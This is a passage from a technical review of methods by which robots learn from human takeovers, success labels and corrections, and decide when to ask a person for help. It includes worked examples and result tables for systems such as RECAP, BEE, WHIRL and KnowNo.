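2. After an attempt with a takeover, the program looks for a point shortly before it where progress fell by more than 0.045 within four steps. It marks the stretch from there until progress recovers or the person steps in.
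3. The critic scores the robot's intended action and the person's action at the moment of the takeover. If it scores the robot's higher, the program subtracts the difference from the critic's targets in the marked stretch.
4. The policy also gets a direct push towards the person's action and away from its own.

If the critic scores the robot's action at 0.6 and the person's at 0.5, the last marked step loses the full difference of 0.1, while the first loses only 0.005 because it may have had little to do with the takeover.

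On five tasks with a physical arm, PACT had an average success rate of 82.5%, compared with 58.0% for HIL-SERL. People controlled 32.3% of steps with PACT and 47.1% with HIL-SERL, and training took 63 minutes instead of 81. The hardest task, moving a part from one peg to another, improved most, from 10% to 62.5%. In a separate test of inserting a block, success after 30 minutes was 90% with the full method, 80% without the direct push and 60% without the correction to the critic.

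On all five tasks, HIL-SERL's critic rated the marked stretches higher than the rewards that actually followed, and PACT's critic rated them lower. PACT's estimates were further off on four of the five. But those rewards include the person's rescue, and a robot on its own would have earned less, so PACT's low estimates are less of a fault than they seem. A more serious limit is that the correction is zero whenever the critic already rates the person's action higher, however much it overrates the drift. The progress model is also less reliable on tasks that involve repetition or going backwards.

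With a humanoid robot, the operator's own movements are part of the difficulty. In *ROVE* (2026), by XPENG Robotics and three universities, operators wear a VR headset and control the robot's whole body and both hands through motion capture. They have to match the robot's posture before taking over, and they can't feel what it touches. Even skilled operators first hesitate, pull a hand back or adjust to the robot's position.

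ROVE calls this the adaptation stage and gives the robot no credit for it. It subtracts 1 point for every step and 500 for a failed attempt. If an attempt needed a takeover, it also subtracts 500 at the end of the adaptation stage, so the success that follows doesn't raise the value of the mistakes or the fumbling before it.

The remaining data are still a mixture of good and bad, so ROVE trains its critic to be optimistic. The loss for each error (the target minus the current estimate) is the error squared, multiplied by τ if the error is positive and by 1 − τ if it is negative. Suppose the same situation leads equally often to a return of −100, after a neat recovery, and −300, after a clumsy one. An ordinary critic would estimate the average, −200. With τ = 0.9, the estimate is 0.9 × (−100) + 0.1 × (−300) = −120, close to the return from the neat recovery. The critic can also learn from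 videos of people doing the task with their own hands, because it evaluates situations, not robot movements.

The program labels the 30% of movements with the highest advantage as good and the rest as bad. A vision-language-action model learns from both, and the robot then favours the good ones. Over three rounds of practice and takeovers, the robot's successes rose from 9 to 16 out of 20 attempts at erasing a whiteboard, and from 17 to 26 out of 30 at putting bread into a toaster. ROVE also did better on average than RECAP, which counts everything after the adaptation stage as good.

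The clearest evidence that clumsy takeovers do harm comes from HG-DAgger, which copied all of them and did worse on both tasks than a policy trained only on demonstrations. It often hesitated, much as the operators had. The evidence for ROVE's timing of the penalty is weaker. When the researchers moved the penalty to the start of the takeover, success on the whiteboard task fell from 13 of 20 to 10 of 20, which could be chance.

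### Learning what the person would avoid

Even a badly steered takeover shows that the person disliked what the robot was doing. *OHP-RL* treats each takeover as a preference for the person's action over the one the robot had proposed. It pulls the policy towards the preferred action and away from the rejected one, with a strength between 0 and 1 that depends on the situation. After a takeover, the program trains this strength towards:

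1 ÷ [1 + exp(Q(robot's current action) − Q(person's action))]

If the critic values the person's action 0.5 higher than the robot's, the target is 0.62. Once the robot finds an action that the critic values 0.5 higher than the person's, the target drops to 0.38. The target is 0 in situations where the robot acted without a takeover, so a correction in one place has little effect elsewhere.

On a physical arm, OHP-RL pressed a bell in 100% of attempts, pushed a ball to its goal in 70% and moved a sandbag in 68%. HIL-SERL succeeded in 98%, 36% and 16%. When the strength of the person's influence was fixed at 0.5, success with the bell fell to 76%, although the learned strength also averages about 0.5. Success therefore depends on where that influence is strong. It was strongest close to the bell, where approaching from the side could knock it over.

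In another test, the person only moved the arm away from danger instead of guiding it towards the sandbag's destination. Success fell from 68% to 52% with OHP-RL, and from 66% to 30% with SiLRI, a method that partly imitates takeovers. A robot that learns what not to do from a takeover loses less when the person's alternative is poor.

The timing of a takeover can also affect the reward. Res-HIL, from Siemens and the Technical University of Munich, penalizes the robot's last three actions before a takeover. It subtracts 0.05 from the reward for the final action, 0.03 for the second-to-last and 0.018 for the third-to-last. At seven actions a second, these three actions span less than half a second. Only the first two takeovers in an attempt count, which limits the total penalty for a robot that needs constant help.

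Res-HIL also starts from a policy that already does part of the job, an imitation policy that learns from 20 demonstrations and then stays fixed. A second network learns a correction to add to each of the fixed policy's actions. If the fixed policy would move the gripper 3 millimetres left and the person moves it 1 millimetre right, the network learns a correction of 4 millimetres to the right. The table shows success rates over 50 starting positions, averaged over three training runs.

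| Task | Fixed policy alone | HIL-SERL, end of training | Res-HIL, after 10 minutes | Res-HIL, end of training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peg in hole, easy | 36% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Peg in hole, hard | 28% | 94% | 64% | 96% |
| Fit a lid into a vent | 44% | 84% | 50% | 100% |
| Route and plug in a cable, two cameras | 46% | 0% | 66% | 88% |
| Route and plug in a cable, three cameras | 70% | 0% | 92% | 100% |

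Iavorskaia and colleagues tested the method on the easy peg task with parts of it removed. With the full method, the robot reached a 100% success rate after 8 minutes. Without the penalty for takeovers, it reached 92% after 30 minutes. Without direct training on the person's corrections, it reached only 20%. Most of the benefit on this task therefore comes from imitating the person, which works because good corrections are fairly easy to make with a SpaceMouse and a single arm.

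A penalty of this kind arrives only after the robot has got into trouble. WHIRL, from Yin, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *How to Learn from What a Human Would Avoid?*, predicts takeovers before they happen. It trains a small world model that forecasts four things about the next step: the situation, the reward, whether the attempt will end, and the probability that the person will take over. The policy gets a bonus for actions with a high value of:

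predicted reward − P(attempt ends) − 0.4 × P(takeover) − uncertainty

Uncertainty is measured by how much five versions of the model disagree. Suppose two ways of gripping a toy brick look equally promising, but the person has a 50% chance of interrupting one and a 5% chance of interrupting the other. The safer grip scores 0.18 higher, which is the difference in probability (0.45) multiplied by a weight of 0.4.

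Yin and colleagues keep the takeover forecast out of the critic because the forecast reflects the operator's habits as well as real danger. This keeps the forecast from biasing the value estimates, but the policy still gives up some reward to avoid takeovers. Unlike potential-based shaping, the bonus is not guaranteed to leave the best policy unchanged.

WHIRL was tested on an arm with a 16-joint hand. ResFiT learns corrections to a fixed policy without human help. The residual baseline adds human takeovers but doesn't predict them.

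| Task | ResFiT | Residual baseline | WHIRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick up a cube | 25 of 30 | 25 of 30 | 30 of 30 |
| Pick up a toy brick | 24 of 30 | 23 of 30 | 29 of 30 |
| Pick up and place an object | 19 of 30 | 18 of 30 | 27 of 30 |
| Pull a drawer | 14 of 20 | 15 of 20 | 19 of 20 |
| Open a drawer, put an object in, close it | 13 of 20 | 12 of 20 | 17 of 20 |

Using takeovers only as extra data did not improve success. The robot succeeded in 93 of 130 attempts with them and 95 without, while WHIRL succeeded in 122. By the end of training on the drawer-pulling task, a person controlled 1.8% of steps with WHIRL, compared with 11.3% with the residual baseline. These percentages are less reliable than the success rates, because the operator knew which method was running during training, and nobody could take over during the success tests. When the researchers switched off only the takeover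 term, the robot needed help for longer on both tasks they tried.

### When the takeover contradicts the reward

In all these tests, the reward mostly matched what the person wanted. The vent task shows what can happen when it doesn't. The lid has to go in one edge first, because forcing it straight through could damage the parts. HIL-SERL forced it through in 16% of attempts, which suggests its training reward didn't rule this out. Its successful attempts took 2 seconds on average, compared with 6 for Res-HIL, which stays closer to the way people did the task.

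It would be harder for the robot to learn to leave a half-full cup on the table. Suppose the classifier gives a reward of 1 for an empty table, and the owner takes over to put the cup back, so the attempt ends with a reward of 0. HIL-SERL's critic then learns that carrying the cup off leads to 1 and putting it back leads to 0, and the robot learns to take the cup despite the takeover.

OHP-RL would still pull the policy towards the owner's action, but with a strength of only about 0.27, because its critic gives the robot's action a higher value. Res-HIL's penalty would have almost no effect by itself, since a success earns 10 points. EIL has no reward that could outweigh the owner's intervention, so it would learn to leave the cup. For the same reason, it would treat an intervention made by mistake as correct.

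Letting the owner also judge the finished table is safer, because the reward and the takeovers then reflect the same wishes.

### One task, one robot, one operator

HIL-SERL trains a separate policy and a separate classifier for every task. To build a whole shelf, Luo and colleagues linked three policies with scripted movements. Fifty household chores at 1 to 2.5 hours each would take 50 to 125 hours of practice, even if every chore were as short as plugging in a cable. Luo and colleagues also varied the scene little and didn't test the robot in unstructured surroundings such as homes. WHIRL was tested with new positions but not with new objects or layouts. With OHP-RL, learning was harder when tasks were long or when success looked different each time, both of which are true of clearing a table.

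The operators were a narrow group too. One person did all the takeovers for WHIRL and followed a strict rule, stepping in only if the robot was about to leave its workspace or had lost its grip on the object, and handing back control as soon as the danger had passed. An owner at home would follow no such rule. Yin and colleagues warn that WHIRL's forecasts reflect the operator's caution and may need recalibrating for someone bolder or more nervous. None of the 2026 studies reports how its method performs with an untrained operator.

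It is also unclear which of the five new methods is best, because none of the studies tests its method against any of the other four. Their results can't be compared through a shared baseline either. ResFiT succeeded in 63% to 83% of attempts in the tests by Yin and colleagues, but in no more than 4% in those by Iavorskaia and colleagues. The tasks, robots and training times all differed, and these differences changed ResFiT's success rate by more than WHIRL's improvement over ResFiT.

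## How do large pretrained robot models learn from human judgement?

Training a small network from scratch works well for inserting a plug or a memory card, but much less well for tasks that last a minute. In *BEE*, Zhao, Yan and colleagues (2026) gave HIL-SERL, the takeover method that had mastered the USB cable task, 90 attempts at hanging a bag of snacks on a rack. The operator had to steer more than 90% of the time, and the robot never succeeded on its own. With the same number of attempts, their own method succeeded 85% of the time, because it started from a vision-language-action model that already moved roughly the right way. But many of the learning rules described so far don't fit the way such models generate movements.

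### Why the earlier methods don't transfer directly

Most recent models generate movements by flow matching or by diffusion, which is closely related. In flow matching, the training program takes a recorded movement a and some random noise ε, and mixes them in a random proportion λ:

mixture = (1 − λ)ε + λa

The network learns to output a − ε, the direction from the noise to the movement. If the recorded movement is 8 millimetres to the right, the noise is 2 and λ is 0.25, the network receives 0.75 × 2 + 0.25 × 8 = 3.5 and should output 8 − 2 = 6. To act, the robot starts from new random noise and follows the network's directions in small steps until the noise has become a movement. Different noise leads to different movements, which is useful when there are several good ways to grip a shirt.

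This procedure produces a movement but doesn't give its probability, which many learning rules need. COACH divides by the action's probability, and PPO (proximal policy optimisation), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, compares the action's probability under the new and old policies. *JKO-GRPO* (2026) explains that calculating the probability means adding up how much the network's directions spread the noise out or squeeze it together along the whole path, which takes too much computation to do for every update. In one of Zhao and colleagues' tasks, the model outputs 50 movements of 16 numbers each at a time, so the path runs through 800 dimensions.

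HIL-SERL has to pass gradients from the critic back through the network that produced the movement, though it doesn't need exact probabilities in the same way. With flow matching, the gradients have to go back through every small step. *Stable and Efficient Real-World Online VLA Post-Training via Asynchronous Replay-Anchored Policy Improvement* (2026) avoids this with a policy that turns noise into a movement in one step. That policy converged within 30 minutes of training, while a variant that used ordinary flow matching, weighted by advantage, succeeded only about 10% of the time after 40 minutes.

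### RECAP: judgement as part of the instruction

Physical Intelligence found a way round the problem in November 2025. Its method, RECAP ("RL with Experience and Corrections via Advantage-conditioned Policies"), turns human judgement into a few words in the model's input. Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025), in *π∗0.6*, describe the method and the model they trained with it, also called π∗0.6. Each round of training goes like this:

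1. The robot attempts the task, and a person labels each attempt a success or a failure. In some attempts, an operator also takes over to correct mistakes.
2. The program turns the label into a reward of −1 for every step, 0 at the end of a success and a large penalty at the end of a failure.
3. A value function learns to predict the return from the camera images and the instruction. In a successful attempt, this is minus the number of steps remaining.
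4. The program estimates each action's advantage by adding up the rewards for the next 50 steps and the change in the predicted value over those steps.
5. If the advantage is above a threshold, the program adds "Advantage: positive" to the model's input, and otherwise "Advantage: negative". Actions from takeovers always count as positive.
6. The model learns to reproduce all the recorded actions, good and bad, given their marks. To use the model, the operator sets the mark to "positive".

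This is called advantage conditioning. It needs no action probabilities because the model still learns by imitation.

Suppose a robot folds a shirt in 250 steps. The table shows the calculation at five points in the attempt.

| What happens in the next 50 steps | Predicted steps remaining, before and after | Advantage | Mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grips the shirt | 300, 240 | −50 + 300 − 240 = +10 | Negative |
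| Lets a sleeve slip | 240, 230 | −50 + 240 − 230 = −40 | Negative |
| Catches the sleeve and folds it | 230, 150 | −50 + 230 − 150 = +30 | Positive |
| Folds the other sleeve slowly | 150, 105 | −50 + 150 − 105 = −5 | Negative |
| Finishes and stacks the shirt | 105, 0 | −50 + 105 − 0 = +55 | Positive |

The advantages add up to +50 because the attempt took 50 fewer steps than the value function predicted at the start. Amin and colleagues usually set the threshold so that about 40% of the data from new attempts is marked positive. Here that means two of the five stretches, so the first is marked negative even though it went slightly better than expected. For T-shirts and shorts, which the robot already folded reliably but slowly, they marked only about 10% as positive.

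If the shirt had instead fallen on the floor at the end, with a penalty of 1,000, the last stretch would have scored −50 + 105 − 1,000 = −945. A good value function would lower its prediction as soon as the shirt began to slide, so most of the penalty would fall on the movement that made it slide. One label per attempt can therefore be enough to score every movement, as long as the value function has learned to detect when an attempt is going wrong.

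### Why asking for "positive" helps

Suppose the data contain 100 grips. In 30 of them the robot takes the shirt by the collar, and 24 of those are positive. In the other 70 it takes the hem, and 14 are positive. A robot that imitates everything will choose the collar 30% of the time. A robot that imitates the positive grips will choose it 24 ÷ 38 = 63% of the time. The operator can strengthen the effect with a number β:

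new policy ∝ π(a) × [π(a | positive) ÷ π(a)]^β

The robot chooses the collar 63% of the time with β = 1 and 87% of the time with β = 2. Amin and colleagues mostly set β to 1, and sometimes to between 1.5 and 2.5, because high values can make the movements too aggressive.

In this small example, discarding the negative grips would also give 63%. Keeping them matters more in a large network, which can learn from bad attempts how cloth moves and how bad grips differ from good ones.

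*Value as Memory* (2026) and *DistAL* (2026) both reuse advantage conditioning. *Value as Memory* notes that this method guarantees improvement if actions with a higher advantage are more likely to count as good. But the improvement is over the average behaviour in the data, which mixes people's actions with those of earlier policies, so the new policy could still be worse than the most recent of those policies. In Amin and colleagues' box-folding task, the number of boxes per hour fell after the first round of practice before rising well above its starting level after the second.

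### Naming the next subtask

π∗0.6 is also a learned planner of a kind. It first writes its next subtask in words, such as "pick up the coffee cup", and then generates movements to carry it out. It updates the subtask less often than the movements. Like other models that plan in words, it can't guarantee that a subtask is possible.

In the model's input, the advantage mark comes after the subtask and before the movements, so it affects only the movements. Suppose an owner labels an attempt a failure because the robot took a half-full cup to the sink. The marks can discourage the movements that carried the cup away, but they don't directly make the model less likely to choose "pick up the cup" next time. RECAP is therefore better suited to improving a robot's movements than to correcting its choice of subtask.

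### Laundry, espresso and boxes

Amin and colleagues tested RECAP on a two-armed robot with simple grippers. People rated several aspects of each attempt's quality, and the researchers combined the ratings into one success label. The table compares the model's throughput, measured in successes per hour, with its throughput before it practised on the robot.

| Task | Time limit | Practice data | Success after practice | Change in throughput |
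|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fold a T-shirt or shorts | 200 s | Two rounds of 300 attempts, no takeovers | Over 90% | Up by half |
| Fold varied laundry (tested on button-up shirts) | 500 s | 450 attempts alone, 287 with takeovers | Below 90% | More than doubled |
| Make a double espresso | 200 s | 414 alone, 429 with takeovers | Over 90% | More than doubled |
| Assemble, label and stack a box | 600 s | Two rounds of 600 alone, 360 with takeovers | About 90% for folding and for labelling | Doubled |

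Failures on the varied laundry and the espresso fell by about half. The robot also made espresso for 13 hours and folded laundry in an unfamiliar home for over two hours without interruption. These are long tasks with liquids and soft materials, so the results are more relevant to housework than results from putting a peg in a hole. Amin and colleagues give no times for people working by hand, but say the T-shirt policy came close to the speed of the expert who demonstrated the task by teleoperation. At that point, people found it hard to provide useful takeovers.

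The researchers also compared RECAP with two other ways of using the same data from the T-shirt task. AWR (advantage-weighted regression) imitates recorded actions but gives little weight to those with a low advantage. For PPO, they replaced the exact action probability with an approximation and had to keep each update very small to keep training stable. Neither method came close to RECAP's throughput, and both struggled to improve on the policy from before practice. AWR reached a reasonable success rate but folded much more slowly. If anything, the comparison favored AWR and PPO, because they used data collected by RECAP's improving policies.

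The test closest to a personal preference involved a single orange T-shirt. The researchers laid it flat in a position from which the robot often folded it with the collar facing down. They counted an attempt as a success only if the collar ended up centred and facing up. After two rounds of 600 attempts, the robot succeeded 97% of the time. Amin and colleagues say it learned this without takeovers, but their appendix lists 658 attempts with corrections for the same test, so it is unclear whether success labels alone were enough.

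### When corrections aren't all good

Marking every takeover as positive makes sense only if operators always steer well. Amin and colleagues acknowledge that taking over disrupts the task, that even experts are inconsistent, and that corrections don't improve finer qualities such as overall speed. If an operator hesitates for two seconds on a robot that receives 50 commands a second, the value function can score those 100 wasted steps low, but the forced positive mark still trains the model to imitate them. ROVE's penalty for the operator's fumbling, described earlier, addresses the same weakness.

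Zhao and colleagues found that training a pretrained model to copy an operator's corrections can make it worse. Their model plugged in a phone charger in 90% of trials before this training and 63.3% afterward.

Their alternative, BEE, trusts a correction only in the directions where people are consistent. It leaves the pretrained model fixed and trains a small network to adjust its proposed movements. A second network, the correction model, predicts how a person would change each proposal and how much such changes vary. BEE then measures how far the adjusted action a is from the predicted human action h:

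distance = (1 ÷ D) × Σᵢ (aᵢ − hᵢ)² ÷ σᵢ²

D is the number of dimensions, such as joint angles, and σᵢ is the predicted spread of people's corrections in dimension i. Training looks for actions that the critic rates highly while trying to keep this distance below 0.3. On the charging task, corrections varied about three times as much in the least consistent joint as in the most consistent one. Because σ is squared, moving away from the human action by the same amount adds about nine times as much to the distance in the most consistent joint as in the least consistent one, where the reward has more influence on the action.

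The table shows success rates from 60 trials per task. DSRL leaves the pretrained model unchanged and learns which starting noise leads to good movements. The other comparison is *RL Token* (2026), a later method from several of the π∗0.6 researchers. It has the pretrained model output a compact summary of the situation, then trains a small actor-critic network on that summary to refine the movements.

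| Task | Before practice | DSRL | RL Token | BEE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plug in a phone charger | 90.0% | 93.3% | 58.3% | 100% |
| Hang a bag of snacks | 0% | 13.3% | 21.7% | 85.0% |
| Align a cloth with a frame | 36.7% | 31.7% | 73.3% | 90.0% |
| Place a bowl (simulated) | 28.3% | 30.0% | 76.7% | 90.0% |
| Average | 38.8% | 42.1% | 57.5% | 91.2% |

The snack result is the most impressive because the pretrained model never managed the task. DSRL could do little there, since it can only choose among movements the model already makes. The average is harder to interpret because, for the charger and the cloth, it counts only the final, delicate phase of the task. *RL Token* had no public code, so Zhao and colleagues wrote their own version, which reached 96.7% on the charger with about three times as much data. BEE's main advantage on that task is therefore that it learns faster.

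People also intervened less when training BEE, controlling 30.5% of steps on average, compared with 49.0% for *RL Token*, but they still controlled 65.3% in the cloth task. Zhao and colleagues add that the predicted spread is less reliable where corrections are rare, and they have not yet tested BEE with several operators. BEE would not be able to distinguish one person's consistent bad habit from a reliable correction.

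Physical Intelligence has since described a newer general model, π0.7 (2026), which it calls steerable.

### Practising only the weak steps

If a task has three steps that succeed 95%, 50% and 95% of the time, the whole task succeeds in 45% of attempts. Raising the middle step to 95% would raise the whole task to 86%, so practising the other two would help little. *From Pretraining to Proficiency* applies this idea in a system called PARTS. The pretrained model carries out the whole task and stays unchanged. At each weak step, a small network corrects the model's movements and is trained with a reward for that step alone.

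A person writes a specification for each weak step. For picking up a LEGO brick, the specification lets the small network change only how far the gripper opens and defines success as lifting the brick at least 5 centimetres and holding it for a second. Coding agents based on Claude Fable 5 and GPT-6 Astra then write the programs that detect when the step begins, judge the result and reset the scene. A person reviews their decisions on sample attempts.

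After 17 minutes of practice at gripping, the robot sorted 82% of bricks in time, up from 54%. After 29 minutes of practice at plugging in a cable, successes at the full task rose from 10 to 19 out of 20 attempts, and the average time for a success fell from 35.8 to 20.1 seconds. Given the same practice time and no takeovers, *RL Token* succeeded 14 times and DSRL 13. With a method that retrained the whole model, successes fell to 4, partly because the robot sometimes failed to unplug the cable, which it had done reliably before.

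The hardest task was putting two earbuds into their case. Success quadrupled, but the reported averages imply that it rose only from 2 to 8 out of 20. A person had to check the automatic labels because an earbud seated in the case looks much like one resting on top of it.

### Choosing the next task instead of resetting

In *Find Something You Can't Do*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2026) remove most of the resets with a system called FIND. It gives a robot eight tasks in four reversible pairs, such as opening and closing a drawer. After each attempt, a language model identifies which tasks are possible in the current scene. The robot then chooses one of these at random, weighting each by 1 minus its recent success rate. If three tasks are possible and their recent success rates are 90%, 50% and 20%, the robot chooses them with probabilities of 7%, 36% and 57%.

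The language model also compares images from before and after each attempt to judge whether it succeeded. GPT-5.6 Terra's judgements matched human labels on all 100 test pairs. Automatic judges did poorly on assembly, but most of FIND's outcomes, such as a cube in a bowl, are easy to see. A small network learns from these judgements to correct the pretrained model's movements, and the robot uses a correction only if the critic scores it higher than the original movement.

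Over five training runs, average success, as judged by people, rose from 55% to 71.9%. In one six-hour run, the robot made 456 attempts, and a person had to step in to fix the scene 30 times. In 21 of those cases, the robot had dropped an object in an awkward position. The longest stretch without help was 48 minutes.

Fang and colleagues acknowledge that FIND depends on a pretrained model that can already do its tasks some of the time, and on tasks that can follow one another. It wouldn't suit a robot learning to fry eggs, for example, because no task in its list could turn a fried egg back into a raw one.

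### Learning from 96 robots

*Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026) describes Collective Experience Learning, in which many robots practise at once and share what they learn. People still label every attempt, but the method uses the labels more simply than RECAP does. It has no value function, and the shared model imitates only successful attempts. When a robot fails, the program takes up to three seconds of recording from shortly before the attempt ended and searches the successful attempts for similar-looking moments. It then trains the shared model on those moments more often. If one robot fumbles a charging cable, it can learn from another that held the cable at the same angle and succeeded.

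Before this stage, people taught the model with demonstrations and takeovers. The researchers then tested it in 120 trials per task, on two robots that had not contributed any training data.

| Task | Robots practising | Success before | Success after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arrange flowers in a vase | 16 | 98.3% | 99.2% |
| Fold a T-shirt | 16 | 85.8% | 98.3% |
| Plug in a charger and put a phone away | 16 | 60.0% | 97.5% |
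| Screw a stool together | 32 | 81.7% | 93.3% |
| Pack a phone and its accessories | 96 | 79.2% | 98.3% |

Six people teleoperating the same type of robot succeeded less often on every task than the robots did on their own, by 16.7 percentage points on average. The operators packed the phone correctly in 75% of trials and completed the charging task in about 72%. The robots were therefore more reliable than these operators were with the same type of hardware, but the study doesn't compare the robots with people using their own hands.

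RECAP also succeeded in 75% of trials at packing the phone. This version was limited to one round of practice and used the older model π0. In Amin and colleagues' box task, success rose in the first round and again in the second, so the comparison doesn't show that the full version of RECAP would do worse.

Learning from its own successes can also make a robot worse. With 16 robots, the model's success rate at packing started at 79.2%. It rose to 86.7% with the search for similar moments but fell to 64.2% when the model imitated all successes equally. With eight robots, the full method made the model worse at packing the phone and assembling the stool. *Mulligan* (2026) likewise found that retraining a policy on its own attempts degraded it. Each robot practised for the same length of time regardless of fleet size, so larger fleets also collected more data, and it isn't clear whether the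 extra robots or the extra data helped.

### How much human work is left

| System | Before practice | During practice |
|---|---|---|
| RECAP | Demonstrations | A label for every attempt, resets, and takeovers in 38% to 51% of attempts on three of the four main tasks |
| BEE | 200 to 900 demonstrations per task and about 20 attempts with corrections | Constant watching, and steering for 12% to 65% of steps on physical tasks |
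| PARTS | 100 to 500 demonstrations per task, many from a public collection; choosing and specifying the weak steps | Resets that the robot can't do, and label checks for the earbuds |
| FIND | 400 demonstrations and a list of reversible tasks | A rescue every 12 minutes on average |
| Collective Experience Learning | Demonstrations and takeovers | A label and a reset for every attempt |

All five still depend on people to show the robot roughly what to do. In *Learning from Fleet Experience*, human takeovers raised average success from 36.3% to 81.0%, and the robots' own practice added the last 16.3 percentage points. *F4R* (2026) reduces the need for further demonstrations by rebuilding each failure in simulation, where the robot then practises. It succeeded 90% of the time in unfamiliar conditions, 18.75 percentage points more than imitation with the same budget.

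A large fleet can still need a lot of human labor even if people never take over the robots. Suppose each attempt to pack a phone, including resetting the scene, takes four minutes. Ninety-six robots would then finish an attempt every 2.5 seconds on average. If each attempt needed 30 seconds of a person's time, twelve people would have to work without a break.

Judging is usually the smaller part of that work. At five seconds per label, judging the 1,200 attempts with the orange T-shirt would take 100 minutes. Laying the shirt out again each time, at 30 seconds per attempt, would take ten hours. The robot would learn only a single preference from this, and only for that shirt.

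## When should a robot leave a decision to a person?

A robot's competence varies from one decision to the next. It may be able to clear an empty plate without asking its owner, but need to ask about a half-full cup. If it could detect the decisions it is likely to get wrong, the owner could leave the room and answer an occasional question instead of watching for mistakes.

When a robot asks a person a question during training, the answer improves the policy and can benefit hundreds of later decisions. During use, the answer settles only the current case, such as whether to leave a cup on the table, so that one decision has to matter enough to justify interrupting the person.

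A robot that asks about every cup saves no labour, because the owner might as well clear the table. A robot that is confidently wrong never asks, and the drink goes down the sink. If the owner's answer is always right, the robot should ask when:

probability of a mistake × cost of the mistake > cost of the question

If losing a drink annoys the owner as much as being asked ten questions, the robot should ask whenever its chance of being wrong is above 10%. That chance is hard to estimate because language models often give wrong answers with high confidence.

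### Turning scores into questions

Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023), in *Robots That Ask For Help*, correct for this overconfidence with a system called KnowNo. A language model writes four possible next steps, labelled A to D, and the program adds E, "an option not listed here". The model then picks a letter, and the probability it gives each letter is that option's score. KnowNo scores letters instead of whole sentences because the probability of a sentence depends heavily on its length.

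A statistical method called conformal prediction then decides which options to keep. It needs calibration cases, which are earlier situations where a person has marked the right option. Each case gets an error score, which is 1 minus the score the model gave to the right option. For N cases and an acceptable error rate ε, the threshold is the error score at this place in the list, counting from the smallest and rounding up:

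(N + 1) × (1 − ε)

With 19 cups and an error rate of 10%, the threshold is the 18th smallest error score, because (19 + 1) × 0.9 = 18. If that score is 0.70, the robot keeps every option that the model scores at 0.30 or more. If only one option is left, the robot carries it out. Otherwise, it asks a person.

| Cup | "Take it to the sink" | "Leave it" | What the robot does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty | 0.91 | 0.05 | Takes it |
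| Half full | 0.56 | 0.38 | Asks |
| Full and steaming | 0.08 | 0.88 | Leaves it |

The method works whether or not the model's scores are accurate. If a new cup comes from the same source as the 19, its error score is equally likely to take any of the 20 places in the combined ranking. In 18 of those places, it is no higher than the threshold, so the robot keeps the right option 90% of the time.

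Errors compound over a plan with several steps, so Ren and colleagues give each calibration plan one score, which is the lowest score the right option received at any step. The chosen error rate then applies to the whole plan.

### What the guarantee assumes

The 90% rate is an average over all the sets of 19 cups the owner might have labelled. About one set in ten would give a true rate below 81%, according to the formula in the KnowNo study. Ren and colleagues used 400 cases and tightened the threshold so that the target rate holds for 99% of calibration sets.

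The 90% also applies to all decisions together, including those where the robot asks. Suppose the robot asks about 60 of 100 cups and always offers the right option. All ten mistakes could then be among the 40 cups it handles alone, and it would be wrong about a quarter of them.

For the guarantee to cover finished tasks, four things have to be true:

- new cases come from the same distribution as the calibration cases;
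- the text given to the model describes the relevant objects correctly;
- the person answers correctly;
- the robot can carry out the chosen step.

A new home can easily break the first assumption. Suppose the calibration cups came from an office where people abandon their drinks, and the model scores "take it to the sink" at 0.9 for every half-full cup. In that office, the model is almost always right, so the threshold is low. In a home where the owner comes back for half of the drinks, the same robot would take every cup without asking.

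Recalibrating with 19 half-full cups from that home would stop this. "Leave it" would be right for about half of them, and the model would give it a score of perhaps 0.08, which is an error score of 0.92. The threshold would rise to 0.92, and the robot would ask about every half-full cup. Calibration can correct the model's overconfidence, but the robot still wouldn't know which drinks the owner wants.

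Ren and colleagues saw a similar effect when they replaced Google's PaLM 2 with OpenAI's GPT-3.5, which was biased towards options D and E. The system still chose the right plan 87% of the time, but it needed help in 86% of cases instead of 67%.

### How often the robot asked

Ren and colleagues tested KnowNo on two physical robots. One sorted three toy foods at a time for a simulated person who liked eggs and fruit but disliked sweets, and the model knew only some of these preferences. The other worked in an office kitchen, where it had to make choices such as whether to put a plastic bowl or a metal one in the microwave. The "Simple Set" method adds options from the highest score down until their combined score passes a chosen level, without calibration.

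| Task | Method | Right plan | Task completed | Trials with a question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting food (target 75%) | KnowNo | 76% | 74% | 92% |
| | Simple Set | 76% | 72% | 100% |
| | Never asks | 41% | 38% | 0% |
| Kitchen (target 85%) | KnowNo | 87% | 76% | 67% |
| | Simple Set | 87% | 75% | 81% |
| | Never asks | 62% | 51% | 0% |

Asking questions roughly doubled the robot's success rate at sorting, and calibration reduced the number of questions it needed to ask. But a person still had to be available in almost every sorting trial. In the kitchen, the robot chose the right plan often enough to meet the target but completed only 76% of tasks, because it sometimes failed to carry out a correct plan.

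*CoFineLLM* (2025) reduces the number of questions by training the language model to produce smaller sets of options. *LLM-based ambiguity detection in natural language instructions for collaborative surgical robots* (2025) applies conformal prediction to requests in the operating room. Several language-model evaluators score each request for different kinds of ambiguity, and the system combines the scores to classify the request as clear or ambiguous.

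### Asking a question or asking for a takeover

A question doesn't help if the robot knows which bin the owner means but can't reach it. Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy (2026), in *When to Act, Ask, or Learn*, extend KnowNo to tell these problems apart:

1. The robot's policy proposes ten movements, and a world model predicts what each would lead to.
2. A vision-language model describes each outcome in words, such as "the robot puts the cup in the dirty bin".
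3. Another model scores the descriptions against the instruction, along with the option "none of the above", and conformal prediction selects which to keep.

If one description is left, the robot makes the movement it describes. If several are left, the robot asks what the person meant. If only "none of the above" is left, a person takes over, and a small network learns from the correction to improve the robot's policy.

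The scoring model first lists what the person might mean. Suppose someone says "put the block in my dominant-hand side hole" and all ten movements lead to the right-hand hole. A model that compares only the descriptions will choose the right-hand hole with high confidence. A model that first assigns a 10% chance to the person being left-handed will give "none of the above" a score of about 0.1, which may be enough to trigger a question.

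In one physical task, the robot had to put a cup into a bin marked "clean" or "dirty", and half of the instructions didn't specify which. A person controlled 6% of steps with this method, 10% when the person watched and stepped in at will, and 16% with a method that requests help whenever several copies of the policy disagree. Yuan and colleagues counted each question as one step. In a block-insertion task, the person controlled only slightly fewer steps with this method than when stepping in at will (5% against 6%), but a person who steps in at will also has to watch the whole time.

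The guarantee now depends on accurate predictions of outcomes. If the world model fails to predict a spill, the robot may confidently choose the movement that causes it. The policy also changes as it learns from takeovers, and each change requires a new calibration.

### Calibrating on finished tasks

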